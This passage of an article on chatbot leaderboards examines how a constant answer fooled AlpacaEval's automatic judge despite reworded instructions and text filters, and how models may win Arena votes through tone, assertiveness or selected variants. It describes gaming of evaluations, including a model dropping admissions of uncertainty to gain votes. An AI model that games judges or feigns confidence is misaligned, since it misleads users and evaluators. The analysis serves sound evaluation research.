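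The constant answer's raw win rate on AlpacaEval was 76.9 per cent. Adjusting for length raised this by nearly 10 points because the regression compensated for the text being short. Such an adjustment corrects for the effect of length on the judge's decision and assumes that the rest of the decision reflects quality. But this text won by confusing the judge about what it was comparing, and a coefficient for style could not correct for that.

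Texts that merely claimed to be excellent won less than 1 per cent of the time. Two simple defences against the successful text failed. Rewording the judge's instructions and keeping the real version secret still left win rates above 90 per cent in a test with a smaller judge. A filter for unnatural text missed an earlier version of the cheat that won 76.8 per cent of the time.

The experiment used judges from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may resist this particular text. Human voters would reject it, so the attack has little bearing on Arena's own rankings. But a benchmark with an automatic judge needs a separate check that answers address the prompt. Even honest answers can score well with such a judge without being better in other respects. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) reports that the preferences of language-model judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

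### Features outside the adjustment

If a leaderboard stops rewarding length, developers might make their models appealing in other ways, much as a policy trained with a length penalty became more confident. The closest evidence is about tone. In April 2025 Arena noted that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and added emojis and five levels of tone to its regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. When the regression included these terms, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose.

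The Llama model was a clear case of a developer tuning a model to appeal to voters. LMArena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and criticised Meta for not making this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena added the publicly released version to the leaderboard separately and tightened its rules.

Caoui also found that answers from OpenAI's and Google's models became more assertive over time, while Anthropic's stayed about the same, and that users strongly disliked tentative answers. Neither Arena's original style features nor its later ones measure assertiveness directly. A model that stopped admitting uncertainty could therefore gain votes, and its adjusted score would rise as if the model had become better.

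This is weak evidence that style control caused any of these changes. Developers also want to please their customers, who may like a warm and confident chatbot, and the unadjusted rankings are still public. Voters' tastes don't seem to have shifted much either. LMArena (2025) found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time in 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. A convincing study would need to show that models changed more on the unadjusted features after August 2024 than they otherwise would have, and no such study seems to exist.

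Developers can also select for appeal without knowing which features produce it. According to Arena's *FAQ*, companies test unreleased variants under codenames, and only those that meet the company's and Arena's requirements for release join the public ranking. If ten variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of models tested before release as preliminary until it has enough votes cast after release. The new votes correct for luck, but they will still favour a variant that won because it was the most charming.

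Arena has also started to rank models on evidence other than votes. Its agent leaderboard, which opened in June 2026, uses signals such as whether users download the files an agent makes, express disapproval or ask it to try again. Arena soon had to fix two of the leaderboard's signals. One measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and a model that was right the first time got no credit. In September Arena began to count every turn it could judge. The other signal measured how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command, and in October Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command.
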